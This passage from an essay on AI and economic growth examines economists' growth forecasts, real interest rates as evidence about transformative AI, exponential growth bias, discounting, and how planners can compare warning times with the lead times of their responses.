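Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the variation as disagreement about its arrival. Nearly all of the roughly 5 percent of variation that lies between scenarios comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. A summary quoted by Marginal Revolution wrongly attributes all of it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

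The result depends on the economists' view that rapid AI would change little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it added 28 points, the same increase in probability would raise expected growth by 3.7 points, and disagreement about the arrival of AI would matter a great deal. So Cunningham's claim could be right for people who already accept that full automation leads to explosive growth, but wrong for the economists in the survey.

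The scenarios also leave room for interpretation. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture robots with different abilities, and the calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because most of those who departed from the scenario did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

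### How far to trust the forecasters

The growth forecasts for 2025–29 cannot be scored until 2030, but many forecasts about AI itself already can be. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of them in *AI Wasn't Overhyped. Almost Everyone Underestimated It* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July.

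The forecasting record looks better for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on five tests of AI ability. The forecasts were about right on two tests and fairly close on two others. The larger errors were underestimates. On the fifth test, a set of cybersecurity problems, the median forecast was 62 percent and the best AI system scored 82 percent. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent.

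In response, it would be reasonable to raise the 14 percent chance assigned to rapid progress. The research tasks that OpenAI's systems now complete already resemble parts of the moderate scenario, though robots are further from matching it.

A correction to the AI forecast does not carry over to the GDP forecast, however. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the chances the economists gave the scenarios yields

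0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

which matches their overall forecast. Someone who raises the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, and lowers the others to 15 and 35 percent, gets 2.9 percent. Even certainty of rapid progress gives only 3.3 percent. To get explosive growth, the analyst has to reject the economists' view of what AI does to the economy, and Todd's scores contain almost no evidence about that. The $100 billion in revenue shows that customers are paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, but it equals only about a third of 1 percent of US GDP.

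The survey deserves more weight than a curve fitted to ancient history for growth up to 2030. Its participants knew the recent growth rate, which Roodman's model ignores, and output rarely departs far from its recent path within five years. Their advantage is much smaller for the 2040s, because nobody has a track record of forecasting the economic effects of machines that can do most jobs, and the participants' own ranges are wide.

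### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices offer a different kind of evidence, since investors lose money if they are wrong. The real interest rate is the rate a lender earns after inflation. Governments sell inflation-linked bonds that can fix this rate for thirty years or more. In the United States these are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS.

If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save. They would rather spend now, while they are comparatively poor, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract their money. The usual formula is

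r = ρ + σ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying before spending the money. The number σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With σ = 1, which economists call log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

With log utility and impatience of 1 percent a year, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

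Now suppose that growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and then jumps to 30 percent. Growth over thirty years averages (10 × 2 + 20 × 30) / 30, or 20.7 percent a year with continuous compounding. If investors are certain of the jump, the 30-year rate is therefore about 22 percent. The ten-year rate stays at 3 percent, because growth remains at 2 percent until a ten-year bond pays out.

If the jump has only a 10 percent chance, it is tempting to average the two rates and expect nearly 5 percent. But investors set the price of the bond, and the correct method is to average what its payment would be worth to them in each future. A bond that pays one dollar after T years has the price

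price = e^(−ρT) × average of (consumption today / consumption in year T)

Without a jump, consumption grows by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.8, in thirty years. With the jump, it grows by a factor of e^6.2, or almost 500, and a dollar is nearly worthless to people that rich. So

price = e^(−0.3) × (0.9 × e^(−0.6) + 0.1 × e^(−6.2)) = 0.366

The corresponding interest rate is −ln(0.366) / 30, or 3.35 percent. Other probabilities give:

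| Chance of the jump | Price today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 80% | $8.25 | 8.3% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 10 percent chance of the jump lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent, since the bond is worth almost nothing in that future. An even faster explosion would hardly change the price. Spread over thirty years, the discount adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual rate. A 10 percent chance of human extinction has almost the same effect, because a bond is worthless if nobody is alive to collect on it.

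Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is nearly certain, but it is hard to tell from them whether investors give it a 2 percent or a 15 percent chance. Many thirty-year plans need to consider chances of that size.

### What Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument from interest rates well known with *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which began as a blog post in January of that year. In the post, they cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent in the United States at the end of 2022 and Britain's 2021 sale of a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of minus 2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who saw the error could profit by betting that real rates would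 rise.

The paper also tested whether real interest rates track future growth. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, countries and years with higher real rates tended to have faster growth over the following decade or more. The paper then used inflation forecasts for 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds, and found the same pattern. The data overlap heavily, and growth in the four countries moves together, so the graphs contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

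Evidence on extinction risk is necessarily indirect. Chow and colleagues cite studies of people who learned that they would probably live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter future, but they provide little evidence of how a bond market would price a risk to everyone.

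Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further. A boom in AI shares could also occur because investors expect a few companies to earn large profits in an otherwise ordinary economy.

### The rise in real yields since 2022

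Real yields have risen a lot since the blog post. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026), an investor's newsletter, puts the 30-year inflation-linked yield at about 2.95 percent on 24 September 2026 and describes a real yield near 3 percent as the first in 25 years. The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure four days later. Long-term rates have eased a little since early October, when the ordinary 30-year yield peaked at 5.66 percent. It had fallen to 5.295 percent by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

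Most of this year's increase in ten-year yields came from a rise in the real rate rather than from inflation fears. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found this by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked yields between late February and late September.

Whether AI explains it is much harder to tell, because the same yield supports very different conclusions. In the example above, the 30-year rate is 3 percent without any chance of an explosion, so a yield of 2.95 percent implies that investors have ruled one out. But suppose that the 1.6 percent of late 2022 was the normal rate and that AI caused the whole increase of 1.35 points. The probability p then satisfies

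−ln(1 − p) / 30 = 0.0135

which gives p = 33 percent. An analyst who set σ at 2 instead of 1 would calculate a normal rate of 5 percent, and would find today's yield puzzlingly low.

Extending the historical relationship between real interest rates and growth to a ten-year real rate of 2.95 percent gives another estimate, growth of about 4 percent a year. Chow and colleagues calculated that a rate of 1.6 percent went with average growth of 2.6 percent over the next decade, and a rate of minus 0.2 percent with growth of 0.7 percent. They warned against taking such predictions seriously, and government borrowing, central bank policy or heavy investment in data centres could also have raised rates.

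The level of real yields therefore cannot show whether investors expect growth to accelerate moderately. It is still evidence against their being nearly certain of an explosive acceleration, which would require a 30-year rate several times as high. In March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. Rates have risen since then, but not enough to close that gap.

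### Yields around new AI models

Comparing yields just before and after AI news removes the need to know the normal rate. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. According to the July 2026 version of the paper, yields fell after these releases. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after the release. Under the formula, yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

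Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from the website Metaculus to sort the releases. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second.

With only 30 dates, the movements in yields could well be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much as they had around the releases. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds, the probability of a movement that large by chance was about 4 percent for all releases and under 1 percent for the 17 that brought AI closer. For 30 days on either side, the probabilities were 13 and 4 percent. A second test, which doesn't assume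 that release dates are random, gave weaker results. The pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Its meaning is even less certain. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, most of the normal annual growth in US output per person. It is hard to believe that improvements in AI made investors so pessimistic about growth.

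Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that do not require gloom:

| Explanation | How good AI news lowers yields | Evidence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | Shareholders get richer, while the people who mainly hold bonds expect to lose income and save more | Fits fast total growth, but the study has no data on who expects to gain |
| More saving by the rich | AI profits go to wealthy households, which save much of them in safe assets | Also fits fast growth |
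| Safer government debt | Growth improves public finances, so lenders accept a lower yield | The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved |

Greater uncertainty could also make people save more, but in the simplest model this explains very little of the fall. None of these explanations shows why there was no rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. Even around those releases, a separate Metaculus forecast of the chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose slightly on average.

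If thirty declines of a tenth of a percentage point had all lasted, they would have lowered yields by three percentage points. Long-term real yields instead rose over the period as a whole, so either other forces outweighed the declines or many of the declines faded. The study is good evidence that investors react to AI news, but very weak evidence about whether they expect faster or slower growth.

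### Trammell's objections

Philip Trammell, co-author of the 2023 review of growth models, objected to the original argument, saying that low rates are compatible with a belief in explosive growth. His first reason was that investors may also fear becoming poor. An extra dollar can lose at most all of its value to them if they get rich, but it can become many times more valuable if they are ruined.

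In the example above, a 10 percent chance of the jump raises the 30-year rate from 3.0 to 3.35 percent. Adding a chance of just under 4 percent that investors end up half as rich as today would bring it back to 3.0. Investors might expect AI to make a small group very rich and leave them poorer, even if the whole economy doesn't collapse. The blog post had argued that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit people widely, but Trammell doubted this, and the models in which wages stagnate during a growth explosion support him.

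The second objection concerns new products. In Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*|Trammell's talk

 on the subject, the example is a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would conclude that extra wealth soon becomes almost worthless, because nobody needs a thousand horses. They would be wrong if someone later invented antibiotics and aeroplanes. If AI creates products that people badly want, a dollar could remain valuable to them even when they are very rich, and they would still have a reason to save. Rates could then stay low during an explosion.

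*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* makes the same objection. A commenter on that post thinks the objection weakens the argument without refuting it. The commenter expects that extra money would still be worth less to people in a growth explosion, and that most investors who saw one coming would expect the same. That seems right for growth of 30 percent a year, since new products would have to be extraordinarily attractive to make a dollar as valuable to people hundreds of times richer as it is to people now.

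New products also complicate the comparison with GDP forecasts. Trammell notes that statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending, and argues that general-purpose robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. A respondent who forecasts 3.5 percent growth with rapid AI may therefore expect life to change far more than it normally would at that growth rate.

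### Comparing a gradual acceleration with both

The hyperbola from the section on curve fitting, with B = 0.55 and growth of 3.4 percent in 2019, gives world growth of about 7 percent a year in 2047. This matches the upper end of the typical economist's range for US growth with rapid AI, although world growth is normally higher than US growth. An analyst who uses this curve as a central forecast is therefore more optimistic than most economists would be even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

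Bond yields are a weaker test of the same curve. On that curve, the economy is 4.3 times as large after thirty years, compared with 2.7 times under steady growth of 3.4 percent. With log utility, investors who were certain of the faster path would require a 30-year rate about 1.5 percentage points higher (ln(4.3/2.7) / 30). Real yields have risen by nearly that much since 2022, but nobody has fully explained why, so bond prices may already reflect a gradual acceleration or may not reflect it at all.

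## How people and institutions misjudge accelerating growth

Using a growth forecast to plan a pension or a power station means working out what the growth rate implies thirty years from now. Most people who try this in their heads get a figure that is much too low. Finance ministries and companies use computers for the arithmetic, but they also rely on rules of thumb, such as ten-year budgets and payback periods, that work well while growth is steady and can go badly wrong when it accelerates.

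### Exponential growth bias

An economy that grows by 5 percent a year for 25 years grows by 239 percent in total. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found that both groups underestimate total growth when the annual rate exceeds 1 percent, though experts are more accurate. Econlib's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes the study's results for this 25-year example. About nine in ten participants underestimated the increase, and only 10 to 15 percent gave an answer between half and twice the correct one. Rewarding participants for accuracy made no difference.

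Someone who forgets about compounding adds 5 percent of the original economy each year and gets an increase of 125 percent after 25 years. In a Mother Jones (2009) post about the study, the writer instead guessed that the economy would double every 12 years and so quadruple in 25. The guess was too high, because the real doubling time is 14 years, but it was much closer than 125 percent.

Psychologists have studied this exponential growth bias since 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers. A typical series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later it reaches 22,026. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) reports that most people extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size, which gives roughly 400. When shown graphs, they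 used about a twenty-fifth, which gives 181.

Those fractions may be unreliable, because Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and criticises researchers for citing it unchecked for decades. The basic finding does not depend on that study, since later experiments with other methods also found that people guess too low. Participants in Wagenaar's later experiments were told to assume that nothing would stop the trend, so an expectation that real growth tends to level off does not easily explain their low guesses.

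Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans. They paid participants for accurate answers to ten questions about the value of investments, and participants, who answered online, could use a calculator or ask a friend. Their model gives each person an accuracy a. Someone with accuracy a expects a quantity that grows at rate g for T years to reach

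(1 + a·g)^T + (1 − a)·g·T

times its starting size. With a = 1 this is the correct answer, and with a = 0 it is growth without any compounding. About a third of the sample had an accuracy of zero, and the median was 0.6. Applied to the growth rates in the first section, the formula gives:

| Growth per year | Years | True size | Size expected with a = 0.6 | Size expected with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
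| 3% | 10 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3% | 30 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 10 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 30 | 2,600 | 147 | 10 |

*Sizes are multiples of the starting economy.*

If an economy grows 3 percent a year for ten years, a person who ignores compounding completely will underestimate its final size by only 3 percent. People can therefore do most ordinary planning without discovering that they have this bias.

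### Saving, borrowing and overconfidence

The bias affects household finances, where compounding matters over long periods. A person who underestimates compounding will think that savings grow too little to be worth the sacrifice. Loans can also look cheaper than they are. Suppose a shop sells furniture worth $1,000 for twelve monthly payments of $100. The annual interest rate is about 35 percent, not the 20 percent that the extra $200 suggests, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

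In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used US surveys from 1977 and 1983 to compare people's errors on a question about interest rates with their finances. Households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter-term investments and loans. In Levy and Tasoff's more recent sample, people with full accuracy had 55 to 90 percent more savings than people with none, after allowing for income, education and age. These correlations may arise because people who handle money badly for other reasons are also bad at compound interest, but Stango and Zinman found little sign that their measure merely reflected general financial sophistication.

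People who know they misjudge exponential growth could look up the answer. To test whether people know this, Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, gave 96 students 32 questions about growing investments. A perfect score earned $25, and students without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answers were worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. By this measure, 86 percent were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

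The students also offered to pay $4.59 on average to use a spreadsheet, though it did not significantly improve their answers. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, likewise found that people greatly overestimate their accuracy. They distinguish errors of arithmetic from errors of understanding. A calculator or spreadsheet can fix only errors of arithmetic, because the user still has to know what to multiply.

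### Presenting growth so that people understand it

During the first wave of Covid-19, many people misjudged how fast cases had already grown. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

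People estimate exponential growth much more accurately when it is described by doubling times instead of growth rates. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate the total after thirty days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). Half of them read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and the others that cases doubled every three days. Both descriptions lead to about a million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. With slower growth, which leads to about 13,000 cases, the medians were 5,000 and 15,000, so doubling times produced a slight overestimate. More than four fifths of the participants expected the others to guess too low, so awareness of the bias was not enough to prevent it.

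Another remedy is to invert the series so that the numbers fall instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest describing inflation by how many litres of petrol a dollar buys. When 35 students extrapolated falling series, the best quarter were about right and the median student took account of more than half of the exponent. Students did better still when they had to estimate the year in which a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always five years after the last figure, and even the weaker students were typically at most two years late. An economist could use both findings by describing productivity as the hours of work needed to produce $1,000 of output, and asking when those hours will halve.

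Logarithmic scales and smooth data also reduce the error, according to *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), but the graph that Levy and Tasoff tried had no effect. More data can make forecasts worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed students the same curve with three, five or seven points. Those who saw seven gave forecasts about a third as high as those who saw three, perhaps because the steps between neighbouring points looked smaller.

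Nearly all of these experiments use a constant growth rate, so they do not test how people judge accelerating growth. The closest question is another one from the Swiss experiment, about how many infections a country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26 to 9 percent. Most students' answers were far too low, and their difficulties with compounding explain only part of the error. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier analysis of the experiment, looked at students who answered this question first. In that group, 66 percent of those who saw growth rates and 76 percent of those who saw doubling times gave a number lower than the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth.

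People therefore seem to underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate, in addition to their ordinary bias. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a gradually rising rate, because the rate fell once and the students knew both values. If people also mistake accelerating growth for steady growth, the two errors add up. The accelerating economy in the first section is 6.3 times its original size after forty years. Someone who expects steady growth of 3 percent would predict 3.3 times, and someone who also ignores compounding would predict 2.2 times.

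### Smith, Malthus and Ricardo

People who understand compounding can still choose the wrong growth rate. Thomas Malthus, for example, built a theory on compounding. In the *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he supposed that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount in the same time. After three centuries, the ratio of people to food would be 4,096 to 13, so hunger, disease or later marriage would have to limit the population long before then.

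Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a country would eventually acquire all the riches that its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. David Ricardo explained in 1817 how this would happen. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer land, where growing a bushel of grain takes more work. Food becomes more expensive, so employers must pay higher wages to keep workers alive, and landlords can charge more for good land. Profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest.

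The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), argues that their reasoning was sound for the economy they knew. Land supplied wool, leather, timber, firewood and fodder for horses as well as food, so any industry that expanded left less land for everything else. Coal removed this limit because it came from underground. By Wrigley's estimate, replacing England's coal with firewood would have taken about a third of the country's land in 1800 and one and a half times its area in 1850.

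Smith died in 1790, too early to see much of this. Ricardo and Malthus wrote while it was happening, and Malthus was still defending the principle of population in 1830. But the change was hard to see in living standards, since British output per worker grew slowly before 1820. High grain prices during the wars with France had also pushed farmers onto poorer land, as Ricardo's theory predicted. Ricardo accepted that machinery and better farming could delay the decline in profits, but did not expect them to prevent it permanently.

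Some of their contemporaries did notice. Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate and statistician, wrote in 1814 that the progress of British manufactures over thirty years was a cause for "wonder and astonishment". In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined that in a century the British Isles would have fifty million inhabitants, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, with machines of unknown design in every house. He expected many readers to think this insane, but the islands had about 49 million people in 1930.

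Macaulay mostly projected past improvement forward, and had no better theory than Ricardo. Von Foerster did much the same with population in 1960 and was badly wrong, so Macaulay's success is a poor argument for trusting trends over theories. Ricardo's forecast failed because it assumed that energy had to come from the land, and figures for Britain's coal output were already evidence against that. Today's projections of steady growth assume that people will keep doing most of the work and research. The closest equivalent to those coal figures is AI companies' reports about their own research.

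### Official projections

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes budget projections for the next ten years, and Congress mostly judges new laws by their effect within that period. If a research programme costs money for ten years and raises tax revenue from the eleventh, the standard table shows only the cost. There is a good reason for the limit: without it, anyone could justify almost any expense by promising large benefits in the 2050s. It also does little harm to the growth forecast itself, since steady and slowly accelerating growth hardly differ over ten years. But it is a problem when Congress uses a ten-year table to decide on something that lasts forty years.

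Projections beyond ten years mostly extend the same steady growth. In its long-term outlook of March 2025, the CBO projects that total factor productivity will grow by a little over 1 percent a year through 2055. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, look 75 years ahead. In their 2025 report, productivity eventually grows by 1.63 percent a year, with alternatives of 1.33 and 1.93 percent. Over 75 years, output per hour would multiply by 2.7 at the lowest rate, 3.4 at the middle rate and 4.2 at the highest. The highest result is only about one and a half times the lowest, while the accelerating economy of the first section goes to infinity in year 67.

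The trustees' range is also narrow on the low side. If productivity growth fell to 0.5 percent a year, as semi-endogenous theory suggests it might, output per hour would rise only 1.45-fold in 75 years. The trustees' alternatives vary the average growth rate but assume that the existing pattern continues, so a reader who treats them as the full range of possible futures will be far too confident.

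For a pension system, steady growth is still a sensible central assumption. A government that promised higher pensions because it expected an AI boom would be in serious trouble if the boom never came, whereas one that assumed steady growth would usually have a surplus if a boom did come. That surplus is less likely if AI drives the growth. Social Security depends mainly on taxes on wages, so if most of the new income goes to the owners of machines, the economy could grow much faster than the revenue that pays for pensions. Forecasters could represent this possibility with a separate scenario in which labour's share of income falls, but not with a single growth rate.

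### Averages of past decades and payback rules

Forecasters often estimate the long-run growth rate by averaging past decades, which is the right method while growth is steady. If each year's growth differs from the long-run rate by about 2 percentage points, for reasons unrelated from one year to the next, an estimate of that rate based on last year alone will typically be off by 2 points, and one based on a twenty-year average by less than half a point.

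Under accelerating growth, the average always lags behind. For the accelerating economy with B = 0.5, the figures are:

| Year of the forecast | Average of the past 20 years | Current growth | Average of the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 7.9% | 12% | 18.3% |

The forecasts are too low every time, and the error keeps growing. In year 20 the gap is about 1.2 points, which could be mistaken for chance, but by year 50 it exceeds 10 points. A forecaster who records past errors will see the pattern well before then. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the lag but make the forecasts noisier.

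Many companies use a payback rule, which requires an investment to earn back its cost within a few years and doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. A machine that costs $300,000 and saves $100,000 a year pays for itself in three years. If it lasts for twenty, it returns about 33 percent a year, so a three-year limit rules out many investments that would be very profitable.

Requiring a quick payback most disadvantages projects whose benefits grow. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on a system that saves $10,000 in its first year and 50 percent more each year after that. The system saves about $81,000 in its first four years, so it fails a test that requires projects to recover their cost in that time. Over eight years it saves about $493,000.

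Short payback periods nevertheless make sense for equipment that soon becomes obsolete, and faster technical progress would make such equipment more common. Better chips may make a data centre uncompetitive within a few years, for example. Accelerating growth would therefore strengthen the case for requiring quick payback on such equipment, but weaken it for land, power lines or training, which could become more valuable as the economy grew.

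### Discounting distant outcomes

Discounting is a more careful way of treating the future than a payback rule, because distant benefits count for less instead of nothing. At a discount rate d, a benefit T years away has a weight today of

1 / (1 + d)^T

At 7 percent, thirty years reduce the weight to 1/1.07³⁰, or 13 percent:

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
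|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 3% | 74% | 41% | 17% |
| 7% | 51% | 13% | 1.7% |

Official discount rates cover much of this range. Circular A-4, a White House instruction from 2003 that President Trump reinstated in 2025, tells US agencies to assess regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The higher rate reflects what private investments typically earn before tax. Britain's Treasury has long used 3.5 percent, with lower rates for effects more than thirty years away.

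Uncertainty about the right discount rate implies lower rates for the distant future. If 1 percent and 7 percent are equally likely, a benefit sixty years away is worth either 55 percent or 1.7 percent of its full value today, which averages 28 percent. A single rate of about 2.1 percent gives the same result. That is well below the 4 percent midpoint because the 7 percent case adds almost nothing to the average.

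Discounting is reasonable in itself. A company that can earn 7 percent elsewhere should not accept less from a project with the same risk. For public decisions, another reason to discount is that an extra dollar will matter less to people in the future if growth has made them richer, as the formula in the previous section reflects. But the discount rate then depends on growth, so an analyst who changes the growth forecast must also change the discount rate.

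With log utility and impatience of 1 percent a year, preventing the loss of 1 percent of everyone's consumption in year 30 matters 74 percent as much as preventing a 1 percent loss today, however fast the economy grows in between. An agency that expects growth of 3 percent a year and discounts at 7 percent multiplies a growth factor of 2.43 by a discount factor of 0.13 and gets only 32 percent, which undervalues the future loss. If it raises its growth forecast to 30 percent but keeps the same discount rate, the growth factor becomes 2,620, and the agency overvalues the future loss at more than 300 times a 1 percent loss today.

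The argument for discounting because future people will be richer also fails for policies meant to prevent a disaster. If the disaster would leave people poorer than we are now, an extra dollar would be worth more to them than to us, even if the average forecast is for high growth.

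## Setting a decision horizon when growth may accelerate

A discount rate determines how much distant years count, but a planner also has to decide how many years to consider and when to act. The horizon should cover the time needed to carry out a decision plus the years during which nobody can cheaply reverse it. For a power plant that takes seven years to build and runs for forty, the horizon should be 47 years, even if its owner budgets only five years ahead.

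A planner can often avoid betting on one growth forecast for so long a period by comparing two lengths of time. The lead time of a response is the time between deciding on it and having it in place. The warning time runs from the date when the data reveal an acceleration to the date when the response has to be ready. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the possible responses and the lead time of each.
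2. For each plausible form of acceleration, estimate the warning time.
3. Start early on any response whose lead time exceeds the warning, or take a cheap first step that shortens its lead time. The rest can wait for the data.

It would be risky to rely on economists to announce the change instead. Fogel points out in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* that economists failed to foresee the extraordinary growth of East and Southeast Asia.

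### A slow rise in growth

The accelerating economy in the first section starts at 3 percent growth, with B = 0.5, and reaches 30 percent in year 60. Suppose that ordinary booms and recessions also move each year's growth by about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), independently of the year before. An analyst fits a straight line to n years of growth rates and asks whether it slopes upwards. The standard error of the slope is

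2 × √(12 / (n³ − n))

With thirty years of data, this is 0.042 points a year. The underlying slope is about 0.079, or 1.9 times the standard error. If the analyst raises the alarm when the ratio exceeds 2, the chances of success are:

| Years of data | Slope (points per year) | Standard error | Chance of an alarm | Years until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4% | 50 |
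| 20 | 0.06 | 0.078 | 12% | 40 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.042 | 45% | 30 |
| 35 | 0.09 | 0.033 | 75% | 25 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 96% | 20 |

The trend therefore becomes detectable after roughly thirty years, about thirty years before growth becomes explosive. Halving the random variation to 1 point would make the trend detectable by about year 22. Recessions lasting several years would delay detection, because neighbouring years would then provide less independent information.

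Thirty years is enough time for almost any response. A government facing this kind of acceleration could plan for steady growth, keep checking the trend and change its plans when the acceleration appeared.

### A small sector that doubles every year

Now suppose that a fully automated sector produces 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. Total growth in any year is 2 percent plus 98 points times the sector's share at the start of that year:

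| Year | Automated sector's share of output | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 18% | 19.6% |
| 9 | 30% | 31.4% |

If growth normally varies by 2 points, chance would produce a year as good as year five about once every twelve years. Year six is much harder to dismiss, because chance would produce growth that high only about once in 240 years. But by the end of year six, only two years remain before the year in which growth passes 30 percent.

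The pattern is visible much sooner in the sector's own figures. By the start of year three, the sector has doubled three times, which leaves six years of warning. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano described a slightly slower version, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. It would add about 5 percentage points to growth when it made up a tenth of output, and 10 points a year or two later.

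The amount of warning thus depends on the form of the acceleration as well as on where the analyst looks. With some assumed lead times, the comparison is:

| Response | Lead time | Slow rise (30 years' warning) | Doubling sector, seen in sector data (6 years) | Doubling sector, seen in GDP (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a tax rate | 1 year | In time | In time | In time |
| Building a power plant on a prepared site | 4 years | In time | In time | Too late |
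| Building a power plant from scratch | 7 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Raising the pension age | 20 years | In time | Too late | Too late |

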